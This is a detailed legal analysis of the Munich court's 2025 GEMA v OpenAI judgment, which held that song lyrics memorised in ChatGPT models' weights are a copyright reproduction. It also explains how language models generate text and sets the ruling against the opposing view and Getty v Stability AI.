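# GEMA v OpenAI: whether song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a copyright reproduction

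## The lawsuit and the terms needed to follow it

GEMA v OpenAI is a German copyright case about song lyrics and the language models behind ChatGPT. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, brought the case. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) decided it largely in GEMA's favour. The court held that two of OpenAI's models contained nine lyrics in a form from which ChatGPT could produce them again, and that this alone was a copy requiring permission. It treated that copy as separate from the files OpenAI made when assembling its training data and from the text ChatGPT showed users.

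The full German text is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Lawyers cite its numbered paragraphs as "Rn.", for *Randnummer*. Legal scholars disagreed about copies inside models before the ruling (Rn. 166). The disagreement is understandable because a language model consists of numbers, and OpenAI argued that no identifiable set of them embodies a lyric (Rn. 96).

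### Parties, songs and models

GEMA manages rights on behalf of composers, lyricists and music publishers (Rn. 2). It has around 100,000 members who create music in Germany, according to the law firm Härting. At the end of 2024 GEMA signed extra agreements for this dispute, in which the lyricists gave it the exclusive right to use their lyrics in AI systems (Rn. 6, 148).

The defendants are two companies in the OpenAI group. The Irish company has run ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. The American company ran it from its launch on 30 November 2022 until then, and offers the mobile app (Rn. 3). GEMA's lawyers sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024 (Rn. 33). GEMA filed its claim on 13 November, according to *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS.

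The songs are "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer, "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, "Junge" by Jan Vetter, and three by Rolf Zuckowski: "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" (Rn. 5). Most Germans would know several of them, which probably helped GEMA. Lyrics of famous songs appear on many websites, and researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is the main reason a model can output a text it was trained on (Rn. 24, 170).

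Both models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now old. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, months before the hearing (Rn. 8). It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as announced that January (OpenAI, 2026), but developers' access through the API did not change at that time.

A German judgment first sets out the facts on which the parties agree, then what each side alleges. Much of this case depends on the agreed fact that OpenAI had trained the models on the nine lyrics (Rn. 12). The court compared the outputs with lyrics whose use in training nobody disputed (Rn. 172), although Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that it could find memorisation even without knowing the specific training data.

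The parties also agreed on what GEMA's lawyers had typed. The lawyers asked for the text of a named song, who wrote it and how the chorus went, and then for the first and second verses (Rn. 27). The chatbot answered without searching the web (Rn. 29). For GPT-4 the lawyers used the ordinary chatbot. For GPT-4o they used custom agents, which are versions of the chatbot with standing instructions, here describing an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely (Rn. 29). OpenAI objected that this role, together with repeated attempts, had provoked the answers (Rn. 88). The instructions contained none of the lyrics. The court's phrase "simple prompts" refers only to the questions the lawyers typed, but GPT-4o also received the standing instructions.

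The answers were altered versions of the lyrics (Rn. 27). The court itself found them recognisable (Rn. 172, 244), though how closely they matched the originals varied a good deal. For five songs the overlap was so extensive that the court had no doubt. When asked for the chorus of "36 Grad", the chatbot produced all 25 words correctly, but it invented the first verse when asked for that next (Rn. 245–247). For "Männer" the court relied on 15 matching words, the first four lines, which were surrounded by invented text (Rn. 248–250). OpenAI called nearly all of the answers hallucinations, meaning false or invented output (Rn. 89).

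### How a language model turns text into numbers and back

GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", a type of neural network. Such a network passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and each connection between units in those layers has a weight, a number that determines how strongly a signal passes along it (Rn. 14). Training adjusts the weights, and the finished model uses them to compute its answers. The court mostly calls them parameters.

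Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a whole number (Rn. 15), so a lyric becomes a list of whole numbers. The network then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token relates to others, and adds a second vector for its position in the sequence (Rn. 15, 17). A mechanism called attention calculates how much weight to give each part of the sequence when processing the rest (Rn. 14).

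In pre-training, the network computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in the training text. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over an enormous body of text, most of these adjustments blend into general regularities, such as grammar or which words go together. But when a text appears many times, its adjustments keep making the same sequence more probable. After pre-training, OpenAI adjusts the weights further with sample questions and ideal answers, and with ratings from people who compare different outputs (Rn. 16).

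To answer a question, the model runs the user's words through the same steps and ends with a score, or logit, for each candidate token. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent (Rn. 19). If z is a token's score and T a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At a temperature of 2 they are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the less likely tokens get more of a chance and the text varies more. At a temperature of zero the software simply takes the top token every time.

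Otherwise the model draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Top-k sampling limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, which excludes very unlikely ones (Rn. 20). The seed is a starting value for the random number generator and determines the random numbers used in the draws (Rn. 21). The model adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, processes the whole sequence again, and repeats this until the answer is complete (Rn. 22).

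Despite this randomness, a model can reproduce a passage reliably if each correct token is probable enough. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 30 tokens, roughly the length of a short chorus, the chance of getting the whole passage is about one in a billion if each correct token has a probability of 50 per cent, and 74 per cent if each has a probability of 99 per cent. GEMA argued that for memorised text the probabilities often come close to 100 per cent (Rn. 40).

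GEMA described the trained model as a fixed function that gives the same probabilities for the same input, with chance involved only afterwards, when the software selects tokens (Rn. 36–37). OpenAI denied that its technology had any such separate stage after the model, and said that probabilities between tokens do not exist in the model until it processes a user's prompt (Rn. 77–78). These accounts are partly compatible, because fixed weights can give the same probabilities each time the same prompt is entered, even if there are no probabilities to inspect before then.

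### Memorisation, regurgitation and the three phases

A model has memorised a training text if its weights allow it to generate that text again, exactly or nearly. Regurgitation is the actual output of a memorised text. A model can have memorised "Atemlos" even when nobody is using it, but it regurgitates the lyric only when it responds to a prompt. Researchers test for memorisation by prompting the model to output the text, which they call extraction, and treat success as evidence that the model has memorised it.

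GEMA likewise distinguished memorisation, as a state of the model, from regurgitation, as an event (Rn. 35). OpenAI rejected this distinction. It said that researchers use "memorisation" to mean only that a model can generate content identical to training content in response to certain inputs, which is ultimately the same as regurgitation (Rn. 82). The definition matters for the outcome because, under OpenAI's, the model contains nothing that a court could call a copy. LG München I sided with GEMA. It defined memorisation as present when the weights contain a complete adoption of the training data, rather than merely information taken from it (Rn. 169).

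To say when copying happens, the court divided the life of a model into three phases (Rn. 166):

1. Preparing the training data: collecting material and converting it into a machine-readable format.
2. Training the model: analysing that material and adjusting the weights.
3. Using the model: entering prompts and receiving outputs.

The court borrowed the scheme partly from a 2024 decision of the Hamburg Regional Court about the image dataset LAION. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the Hamburg case was about copies made to build a training data set, whereas the Munich court dealt with what happens later. GEMA did not sue over the preparatory copies (Rn. 200). Its claim about the models belongs to the training phase (Rn. 167), although any memorised lyric stays in the weights as long as the model exists.

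Views of the case differ over which of these acts infringes copyright. The Munich court found infringement both in the lyrics memorised in the weights and in the output. Those who think weights hold only learned patterns argue that the model itself infringes nothing, so a rightholder has to base a claim on the copies made beforehand or on the output. A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) stresses that Getty had neither alleged nor proved that any of its works were memorised in those weights.

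A middle position accepts that weights can be a copy, but only of text that users can get out easily. Others focus on training, arguing that a developer copies and processes works to train a model and needs a licence or an exception for that, whatever remains in the weights. This is closer to the American approach in Kadrey v Meta. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in that case examined copying for training under the fair use doctrine and did not analyse weights as copies. One could also treat the lyric in the chatbot's answer as the only copy that counts.

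### The legal terms

*Reproduction* is the copying that section 16 of the German Copyright Act and Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive (the InfoSoc Directive) reserve for the rightholder. German case law requires the work to be physically fixed in a form that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (Rn. 180). An MP3 file of a song is a reproduction even though compression discards some of the sound data (Rn. 183).

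*Fixation* means that a physical carrier embodies the work. A lyric printed in a songbook or saved on a hard disk is fixed, but one that is sung and not recorded is not. *Indirect perceptibility* means that people can perceive the work only with a technical aid. A song on a memory card qualifies because a phone can play it (Rn. 188). The court treated the chatbot as this kind of aid (Rn. 189).

The *text and data mining exception* permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. It is set out in section 44b of the German Act and Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive). A company could rely on the exception to download ten thousand newspaper articles and count how often certain words occur together. GEMA had declared an opt-out on its website (Rn. 7), but OpenAI disputed its validity (Rn. 100). The court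 did not need to decide whether the opt-out was valid, because it held that the exception does not cover lyrics memorised in a model (Rn. 204).

*Making available to the public* is a separate exclusive right under section 19a of the German Act. It means letting the public access a work at a place and time of their choice. Someone who posts a lyric on an open web page makes it available even if no visitor reads it (Rn. 260). Unlike reproduction, making available does not depend on a physical fixation (Rn. 262).

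### The result

GEMA won on both of its copyright claims. LG München I ordered the two companies to stop reproducing the lyrics in their models and in the chatbot's outputs, and to stop making them available in those outputs. The companies can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. They must also disclose to what extent they used the lyrics and what they earned from doing so, and they owe damages that are still to be calculated. The court held the companies responsible for the outputs because they had chosen the training data, run the training and operated the models (Rn. 277). It rejected OpenAI's argument that users make the outputs by writing the prompts (Rn. 106).

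The claim that failed was that OpenAI had violated the lyricists' general right of personality because ChatGPT credited them with garbled lyrics. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the chatbot had named the bands instead (Rn. 303). In the other cases, the court reasoned that the texts were still reworkings of the lyricists' own songs, not somebody else's work, and that the false attribution affected only their professional lives, without grave consequences (Rn. 305–306). The judgment is not final. An appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026) on 31 July 2026.

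## The court's view: a lyric that can be retrieved is fixed in the weights

LG München I first found as a fact that the nine lyrics were in GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Rn. 168–175), then held that their presence there was a reproduction in the legal sense (Rn. 176–190). In the court's view, scholars had disagreed about copies inside models partly because they started from different facts (Rn. 166). The court therefore distinguished copies that only help to digitise or analyse a text from copies that stay in the finished model, and looked for evidence that these lyrics had stayed.

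### How the court established memorisation

Nobody can read the lyrics of "Atemlos" directly from GPT-4's weights, and GEMA could not inspect the weights anyway, because users reach the model only through the chatbot (Rn. 51). GEMA therefore asked for prima facie proof, a rule that lets a German court infer a fact from the typical course of events unless the other side shows a realistic alternative. GEMA argued that when someone feeds lyrics into a system and the same lyrics come out, the system has typically stored them. OpenAI replied that no such rule of experience exists (Rn. 98).

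The court declared itself fully convinced under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets judges weigh the evidence freely (Rn. 168), rather than relying on a prima facie case. This puts GEMA in a better position for the appeal. OpenAI could have defeated a prima facie case by showing a realistic alternative explanation, but an appeal court must accept the lower court's findings of fact unless there are specific grounds for doubting them.

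For the technical background the court relied on three research papers that GEMA had filed: one by Carlini and colleagues from 2021 on extraction from language models, one by Yang and colleagues from 2024 on models that write code, and one by Cooper and Grimmelmann from 2025 (Rn. 169). It described two ways of proving memorisation (Rn. 171). If the training text is known, one can ask the model for it with a simple prompt and compare the answer with the original, provided the text is long enough. If it is unknown, researchers measure how certain the model is of its own output, using quantities called entropy and perplexity. Entropy describes how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, and it is close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives to the n tokens of a passage:

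perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 10 per cent, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were picking at random from ten tokens at each step, while a probability of 99 per cent for every token gives a perplexity of about 1.01. A value that low for a long and unusual passage suggests that the training data included the passage.

The court did not need these measurements, because OpenAI had not disputed that the lyrics were in the training data (Rn. 172). It compared the texts and then reasoned by elimination, much as GEMA had proposed (Rn. 52). With web search excluded, the words in the answers could have come from the lawyers' prompts, from chance or from the model. The court ruled out the prompts (Rn. 173–174) and chance (Rn. 175).

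The court ruled out chance in two sentences, citing the length and complexity of the lyrics. It did no calculation, but a rough one supports its conclusion. Suppose a model can produce fluent German but was not trained on "36 Grad", and that it predicts each next word of the chorus correctly one time in three, which is generous. Its chance of getting all 25 words right is then about one in 850 billion. OpenAI complained that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times (Rn. 88), but even a thousand attempts would only raise the chance to about one in 850 million. For the 15 matching words of "Männer", the same assumption gives a chance of about one in 14 million for a single attempt. The argument is weaker for shorter or more conventional passages, which is why the short ones remained in dispute.

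The court said that the outputs were not the result of chance or of "statistical regularities" (Rn. 175), but the reason it gave rules out only chance. A few paragraphs later, it held that a model can contain a lyric because of statistical information acquired in training (Rn. 183). The two passages are consistent only if the first refers to general regularities of German, such as which words often rhyme or occur together. A memorised lyric is also a statistical regularity, but it comes from a single text.

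The court's finding also goes beyond what the outputs show. Its definition of memorisation requires a complete adoption of the training data (Rn. 169), and it later wrote that the lyrics had gone into the weights completely (Rn. 203). Yet the chatbot invented the first verse of "36 Grad". GEMA argued that the model holds every lyric in full and that the random selection of tokens introduces errors into some of them during output (Rn. 42). That may be right, but answers with invented verses cannot prove it. Whether the weights hold the full lyrics matters little for the injunction, which forbids reproducing them "in whole or in part". It would matter more if the extent of the copying affected the damages.

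### OpenAI's riddle

OpenAI's main response to the comparison was that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show that users can do this, it submitted its own example, a 13-part riddle (Rn. 173). Under the prompt, each part had a one-word answer, and the chatbot had to join the answers into a sentence, in lower case and without comment.

The chatbot's answers to the tasks formed a string of 13 words, nine from the chorus of "Atemlos" interleaved with four from the chorus of "36 Grad" (Rn. 174). In one task, it had to multiply six by six and write the result as a number. In another, it had to give the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper when it won the 2014 World Cup. The answer, Neuer, also means "new". The abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, BIS, is the German word for "until". For another word, the chatbot had to remove "Lauf" from "Laufrad", a child's balance bike,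 and add a G to get "Grad", or "degrees".

The court agreed with OpenAI that users can provoke outputs. But it thought OpenAI's example, a riddle, made GEMA's method more plausible and confirmed the finding of memorisation (Rn. 173). OpenAI had needed 13 clues to obtain 13 words, while GEMA's lawyers had asked a few short questions and received recognisable lyrics. The court said the riddle's instructions were complex and led away from the meaning of the memorised text, whereas GEMA's prompts did not (Rn. 174).

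This is the most convincing part of the proof, and the court could have made more of it. The riddle's clues fix every word and the order of the words, so someone who has never heard either song can solve it. A model trained on neither song could too, using only arithmetic and general knowledge. But nobody can answer "What are the words of 'Atemlos'?" without already having the words or looking them up. Provocation can therefore be told from retrieval by asking whether the user or the model supplied the sequence of words.

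The court did not discuss the GPT-4o agents at this point, although OpenAI had objected to their role as experts on lyrics (Rn. 88). By the same test, the objection does not show that the words came from the prompt. An instruction to act as an expert may make a chatbot more likely to answer, and perhaps to invent, but it does not contain the words that follow the first line of "Bochum". The instruction could still affect how often an ordinary user would receive the lyric, which is a separate question.

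The court also described simple prompts as a means of proving memorisation, and said that a model can output training data without them (Rn. 171). A lyric that appears only after an elaborate prompt may therefore be memorised too, but the rightholder would find this harder to prove, because a longer prompt makes it easier to suspect that the user supplied the text.

### The legal concept of reproduction

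After finding the lyrics in the models, LG München I turned to section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. German courts must therefore follow the EU concept of reproduction, which has the same meaning in every member state (Rn. 177). The EU legislature intended this concept to be broad, as recital 21 of the directive shows, and Article 2 covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copying "by any means and in any form". The directive's main aim, a high level of protection for rightholders, also supports a broad reading.

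The court concluded from the words "in any form" that a copy need not be identical to the original (Rn. 178). Courts had already treated digitised printed works, songs in MP3 format and an image search engine's thumbnails as reproductions. A copy need not last either. In a case about pubs that showed Premier League football with foreign decoder cards, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the right can cover even the fragments that pass through a satellite decoder's memory and across a television screen (Rn. 179). This weakens OpenAI's point that it keeps adjusting a model's weights after the initial training (Rn. 83). If a fragment that disappears almost at once can be a copy, later adjustments do not prevent the weights from being one in the meantime.

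In two of these cases, however, the party that made the copies was not liable for them. The CJEU held that the decoder fragments were exempt as temporary copies. In the thumbnail case, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, held that the artist had in effect consented by putting her pictures online without blocking search engines. A broad concept of reproduction causes few problems if exceptions and consent permit the harmless copies. LG München I applied the broad concept but rejected both the text and data mining exception (Rn. 204) and consent (Rn. 219), so the outcome for OpenAI depended almost entirely on whether the weights were a copy.

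Neither EU nor German legislation fully defines reproduction (Rn. 180). The court therefore used the BGH's definition, a physical fixation that makes the work directly or indirectly perceptible, which the BGH most recently repeated in its *Manhattan Bridge* decision of October 2024. The court found the same idea implied in CJEU case law.

### Probability values and the MP3 comparison

OpenAI argued that the lyrics are not fixed in the model because it contains numbers and no text, and not even probabilities until a user enters a prompt (Rn. 78, 96). The court replied that it makes no difference if the lyric is fixed in "mere probability values" (Rn. 183), citing a 2024 article by von Welser in the intellectual property journal GRUR. According to recital 5 of the directive, copyright should respond to new forms of exploitation that technology makes possible. The court read this as a principle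 of technological neutrality, under which the existence of a copy does not depend on the technique used to embody the work.

This is sensible, because all digital text consists of numbers. An ordinary text file holds a lyric as a series of character codes, and a compressed file does not even hold one code for each letter. If the method of encoding decided the matter, anyone could escape the reproduction right by inventing a new encoding. But neutrality only means that the law excludes no technique in advance, which does not establish that a particular technique has stored a particular lyric.

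The court's main illustration was the MP3 file. An MP3 encoder splits sound into frequency bands, estimates which parts a listener will not notice, such as a faint tone next to a loud one, and discards those parts or stores them less precisely. At a common setting of 128 kilobits per second, the file is about one eleventh the size of the CD version. Much of the original signal is permanently lost, and a person can't make sense of the remaining bits by looking at them. The file is still a reproduction, as the CJEU accepted in *Copydan*, a case about memory cards in mobile phones (Rn. 183).

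The MP3 comparison answers two objections to treating the weights as a copy. A file can be a copy even if it has lost information and people need a machine to read it. But an MP3 file is made from one song to preserve it, and any standard player produces practically the same sound from it each time. A language model uses the same weights for an enormous number of texts, the software selects tokens partly at random, and OpenAI says that it did not design its models to regenerate training data (Rn. 81). The lack of intention does not help OpenAI against an injunction, for which German copyright law requires no fault. The shared weights and the variation in the answers are more serious objections, and the MP3 comparison does not address them. It shows that a lyric stored in altered form can still be a copy, but this helps only if the weights are already known to contain the lyric.

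The court set its own threshold for fixation, which is met if the statistical information derived in training enables the model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics (Rn. 183). Most of this wording comes from OpenAI, which had told the court that its model was "merely" able to generate statistically probable sequences from such information (Rn. 76), in order to show that nothing had been stored. The court accepted this description and added the requirement that the sequences be recognisable as the lyrics. It did not require an identifiable data record within the model, and compared the weights to a kind of JPEG file whose information is scattered (Rn. 184).

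### The chatbot as the technical aid

The court found perceptibility easier to establish. In its view, people could perceive the lyrics in the models without difficulty by entering simple prompts into a chatbot on a device with a screen, just as they use a phone to hear the songs on its memory card (Rn. 188–189).

Under the BGH's formula, indirect perception by humans is enough for a reproduction. This rules out a symposium speaker's view, reported by Suilmann in *Generative KI im Spiegel*, that there would be no reproduction even if a trained system stored its source material, because humans could not perceive it directly. A rule requiring direct perception would also exclude vinyl records, although section 16(2) of the German Act expressly covers sound recordings.

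A better objection concerns the prompt. GEMA said that perceiving the lyrics requires the software that selects tokens, the chatbot's interface and the user's input (Rn. 54). The first two resemble a record player, but the input does not. A prompt can contain any words, including the lyric itself, whereas pressing a button adds no music to a record. Had GEMA pasted half of "Junge" into the chatbot, the answer would have been much weaker evidence of what was in the model. The comparison with a player therefore works only for prompts that leave the lyric out, as GEMA's did but OpenAI's riddle did not.

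The court also said, though it did not need to, that difficulties in perceiving a work do not rule out a reproduction (Rn. 189). Such difficulties may mean that the public has no access to the work, but the reproduction right does not require public access. A copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. The court acknowledged that Raue takes the opposite view in a leading commentary on the German Act.

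The court's position has a good argument behind it, because a hard disk full of songs still contains copies when its owner protects it with a password and tells nobody. But the position has large consequences for language models. A filter that stops a chatbot from displaying lyrics would not remove the copies in the weights, and a company could infringe by keeping a model on its own servers and never offering it to anyone. The court did not need to take this position to decide the case, since it had already found that these lyrics were easy to retrieve. A higher court could reject the remarks about difficult access and still uphold the judgment.

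OpenAI also argued that a reproduction must allow repeatable playback, because section 16(2) refers to devices for the "repeatable" playback of images and sounds. The court rejected this argument on two grounds (Rn. 190). It reasoned that the legislature added the provision in 1965 to make clear that records, tapes and films were covered, so the provision was meant to open the reproduction right to new technology, and that Article 2 of the directive does not require repeatability. It also found that GEMA had shown repeatability anyway, by submitting further outputs for all nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had obtained these with several kinds of simple prompt, including one that asked for a song's guitar chords and, if the chatbot gave only the chords, for the lyrics as well.

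The historical answer is the stronger one. Additional outputs show that the chatbot produced a lyric more than once, but not how often it failed to. OpenAI had pointed out that the outputs were inconsistent (Rn. 87). The court gave no success rate, but on its own reasoning it did not need one, because a lyric that can be retrieved only some of the time is still fixed in the weights.

### Whether "reproducibly contained" proves fixation or assumes it

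The court found that the lyrics were embodied in the model because they were "reproducibly contained" in it. It said that it could leave open how memorisation works in detail (Rn. 186). It made no difference to the court whether one speaks of storing and copying or, like OpenAI, of a model whose parameters reflect patterns learned from the entire training set.

One can object that the court's reasoning is circular. OpenAI had argued from the start that no output, however obtained, allows a conclusion about physical fixation in the model (Rn. 97). The court first defined memorisation as the presence of the training text in the weights (Rn. 169), then allowed GEMA to prove memorisation by comparing outputs (Rn. 171), and concluded that a lyric the model can reproduce is embodied in it (Rn. 186). No one examined the weights. If "contained" just means that the model can output the lyric, the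 court's definition already included its conclusion.

As far as the facts are concerned, I think the court's argument survives.

If a developer trained two models the same way but included "Atemlos" in the training data of only one, only that one could output the lyric when prompted for it. The prompt is the same for both, so the difference must lie in the weights.

Information theory can measure this difference. Specifying a token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A chorus of 30 tokens therefore takes about 48 bits with a model that gives each correct token a probability of one in three, and less than half a bit with one that gives each a probability of 99 per cent. The second model's weights supply the missing 47 bits or so, whereas in OpenAI's riddle the clues supply them. The court's reasoning contains no measured probabilities and no comparison with an untrained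 model, but agreed training data, simple prompts and long matching passages are a reasonable substitute.

Some of OpenAI's own statements support this view. The company accepted that the training data had contributed to the shape of the parameters (Rn. 96). It also said that nobody can yet make a model unlearn a particular text, because the training cannot be undone (Rn. 84). The second statement implies that something of the text remains in the model, but it also helps OpenAI, because a text that nobody can remove is hard to describe as a separate object inside the model.

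The legal half of the argument is easier to challenge, because information about a lyric can exist without being a fixation of it. A singer who knows "Über den Wolken" by heart can reproduce it on request, yet nobody regards the singer's brain as an infringing copy. The court did not discuss this comparison, but it could have answered that the weights are data on servers, some of them in Germany (Rn. 4), and that a company can duplicate, move and commercially use that data. That answer depends on the physical carrier, however, which the phrase "reproducibly contained" does not mention.

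The court's approach also makes the two parts of the BGH's formula, fixation and perceptibility, hard to tell apart. One can inspect a vinyl record's groove without playing it, but here the same chat transcripts prove both that the lyrics are fixed and that people can perceive them. The fixation requirement still excludes lyrics that the user types in or that the chatbot finds on the web, and it requires something to remain in the model between conversations. Even so, Rn. 186 is best understood as a legal decision about what fixation means: a carrier embodies a work if it holds enough information to make the work recognisable again without the user supplying it. The court's reasons for this, the breadth of the EU concept and technological neutrality, are good ones, but they concern the purpose of copyright and add no evidence about GPT-4.

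Researchers do not yet fully understand what the individual layers of a neural network do (Rn. 18). Because the court left the mechanism open, its judgment does not depend on their finding out. But an appeal court with a stricter idea of fixation would find little in the judgment about where or how the lyrics are stored.

The court's reasoning is also limited to memorised works, which makes it narrower than some summaries suggest. Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026), in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, describe the court as finding that AI training creates reproductions inside generative models. But the court accepted that a developer may transfer mere information from training texts into the weights, such as rules of syntax, common expressions and relations of meaning (Rn. 202). On this reasoning, the weights would not contain a copy of a song that was in the training data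 but that the model cannot reproduce.

### Support among German scholars

Sesing-Wagenpfeil, whose 2024 article in the journal ZGE the court cites repeatedly, makes the best argument for the court's view of fixation. He describes memorisation as a shaping of paths within the model that is strong enough to capture the protected syntax of a work (Rn. 184). This means that training has made one continuation so much more probable than the others at each step that the model tends to follow the order of the original.

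This fits what copyright protects in a text. In *Infopaq*, a case about newspaper extracts, the CJEU explained that an author's creation lies in the selection, order and combination of words, not in the individual words (Rn. 162). A model needs no separate copy of each word of "Bochum", because it uses the same words for many other texts. If it preserves their order, it preserves the part that belongs to Grönemeyer. The Munich court used this passage only to show that the lyrics are protected works, but the passage supports the finding on fixation at least as well as the MP3 comparison does.

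Pesch and Böhme, writing in GRUR in 2023, supplied the JPEG comparison and the argument that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to the parameters can perceive it (Rn. 184, 189). The court also drew on their warning that training can create copies that rightholders can no longer trace (Rn. 219). Wandtke had recognised copying inside models as an interference with authors' rights in 2019 (Rn. 166). All three wrote before the judgment, so their work supports only its premises, not its treatment of the nine songs.

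The lecture slides *GEMA vs. OpenAI* by Achim Förster (2026), a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt, cite both agreement with the judgment and clear criticism of it. Hofmann, writing in the copyright and media law journal ZUM in 2026, called the ruling "convincing at its core". Peukert argued in the same journal that the court had artificially split a single process, from prompt to output, into separate acts. Peukert also objected that an output is not settled before the model generates it, and that the parameters do not represent any particular work.

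## The opposing view: weights hold learned patterns, not copies

Peukert's objection that the parameters represent no particular work was also the core of OpenAI's defence. The company accepted that training on the nine lyrics had helped to shape the weights (Rn. 96), but denied that this influence amounts to a copy. A text can influence something without being contained in it. If a linguist reads ten thousand German songs and writes a grammar of song lyrics, every song has influenced the book, but no one could recover the lyrics from it.

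### No record that anyone can point to

In the pleadings that LG München I summarised, OpenAI argued that a trained model contains relationships among all the tokens of the language, derived from the whole dataset, and no particular training text (Rn. 76). It therefore denied that a model is a database in which software looks up a stored text (Rn. 80). It described each answer as an independent text, generated step by step, whose words even the operator cannot know beforehand (Rn. 80–81). It added that a model may get a fact right simply because it was trained statistically on a great deal of text (Rn. 81).

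OpenAI based its legal argument against fixation on this account (Rn. 96). It said that with every earlier technology, one could objectively determine which data embodied a work, even if the data were in fragments. It argued that this is impossible with a language model because neither a single weight nor several together represent a particular sequence of words. It also argued that, without a prompt, no one can determine the probabilities GEMA pointed to.

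The way training works gives this argument some force. The software takes a small batch of examples, calculates for each one how every weight should change to improve the prediction, and moves the weights in the average direction. If w is the list of weights, B the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ the gradient of the error for example i, and η a small step size, one step is

w(new) = w(old) − η · (1/B) Σᵢ gᵢ

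The same method trains image generators. According to the technical description agreed by the parties in Getty Images v Stability AI, a single example has only a limited effect because it competes with the others in its batch, and training progresses best when many examples would change the weights in the same way (para 555). A finished weight is the sum of a huge number of these training steps. "Atemlos" contributed to some of them, but each step also depended on the weights left by earlier steps, so nobody can simply subtract the song afterwards.

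A song could still be recoverable from the weights even if, as OpenAI argues, they reflect the whole training set. Suppose someone wants to store the numbers 7 and 3 but writes down only their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. Both results depend on both original numbers, yet the originals can be recovered. Adding 10 and 4 and halving the result gives 7, while subtracting 4 from 10 and halving the result gives 3. Whether a lyric is still recoverable is therefore a question of fact that OpenAI's premise does not settle.

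The court replied that breaking a lyric down into parameters does not prevent it from being reproduced in the model, since the parameters are all there, and compared the result to a progressive JPEG file (Rn. 184). An ordinary JPEG file stores a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels, one complete block after another. A progressive file stores it in several passes. The first typically holds only a rough value for each block, such as its average brightness, and later passes add detail, which is why the picture looks blurred at first on a slow connection. The data for a face in one corner are spread across the whole file, but the file is still a copy of the photograph.

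The JPEG comparison shows that a copy need not be stored in one place, but OpenAI had already allowed for fragmented records (Rn. 96). Every bit of a JPEG file serves one picture, and the file format determines which bits belong to which block. But the weights that help a model to produce "Bochum" may also help it to answer questions about tax law. A closer comparison would be a compressed archive in which thousands of files share a dictionary of recurring passages. Even there, the software uses an index to find where each file begins, whereas a chatbot depends on the user's prompt for that.

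OpenAI's point about probabilities is weaker. A JPEG file doesn't contain the colours of its pixels either, because software calculates them when someone opens it. The claim that nobody can determine the probabilities is also hard to reconcile with the agreed fact that developers using the API can request each token's probability before temperature and sampling affect the choice (Rn. 23). A developer could have asked for one of the songs and seen the probability of each next word.

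The court went further and held that fixation does not require anyone to be able to delimit the data at all (Rn. 185). It addressed CJEU decisions that Leistner and Antoine had cited in GRUR International in connection with such a requirement. The main one is *Levola Hengelo* (2018), on whether copyright can protect the taste of a spreadable cheese. The CJEU held that authorities must be able to identify clearly and precisely what copyright protects, and that taste fails this test because it depends on subjective and variable sensations. *Cofemel*, about clothing designs, repeated the passage, and *Brompton*, about a folding bicycle, referred to it. All three cases concern what counts as a work, and they do not help OpenAI because anyone can identify the text of "Junge".

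The court also declared that the fixation in the model is an object identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity, citing *Cofemel* for the standard. If that standard applies only to works, the court did not need to show that the fixation meets it. If it applies to copies too, the court's one-sentence statement is not enough, since the only object the court could identify was the model as a whole. Identifiable copies are useful in practice because a rightholder can normally have them deleted without destroying anything else. OpenAI told the court that an injunction against copies in the model would force it to shut down its German service (Rn. 117). However, the difficulty of removing a copy affects whether the remedy is proportionate, not whether the copy exists.

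### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich judgment, a London court had accepted the view that weights hold learned patterns, not copies, in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty Images licenses photographs, and Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. During training, software compresses each picture into a smaller representation and adds random noise. It then adjusts the weights so that the network can use the picture's caption to help predict the noise (para 555). The trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

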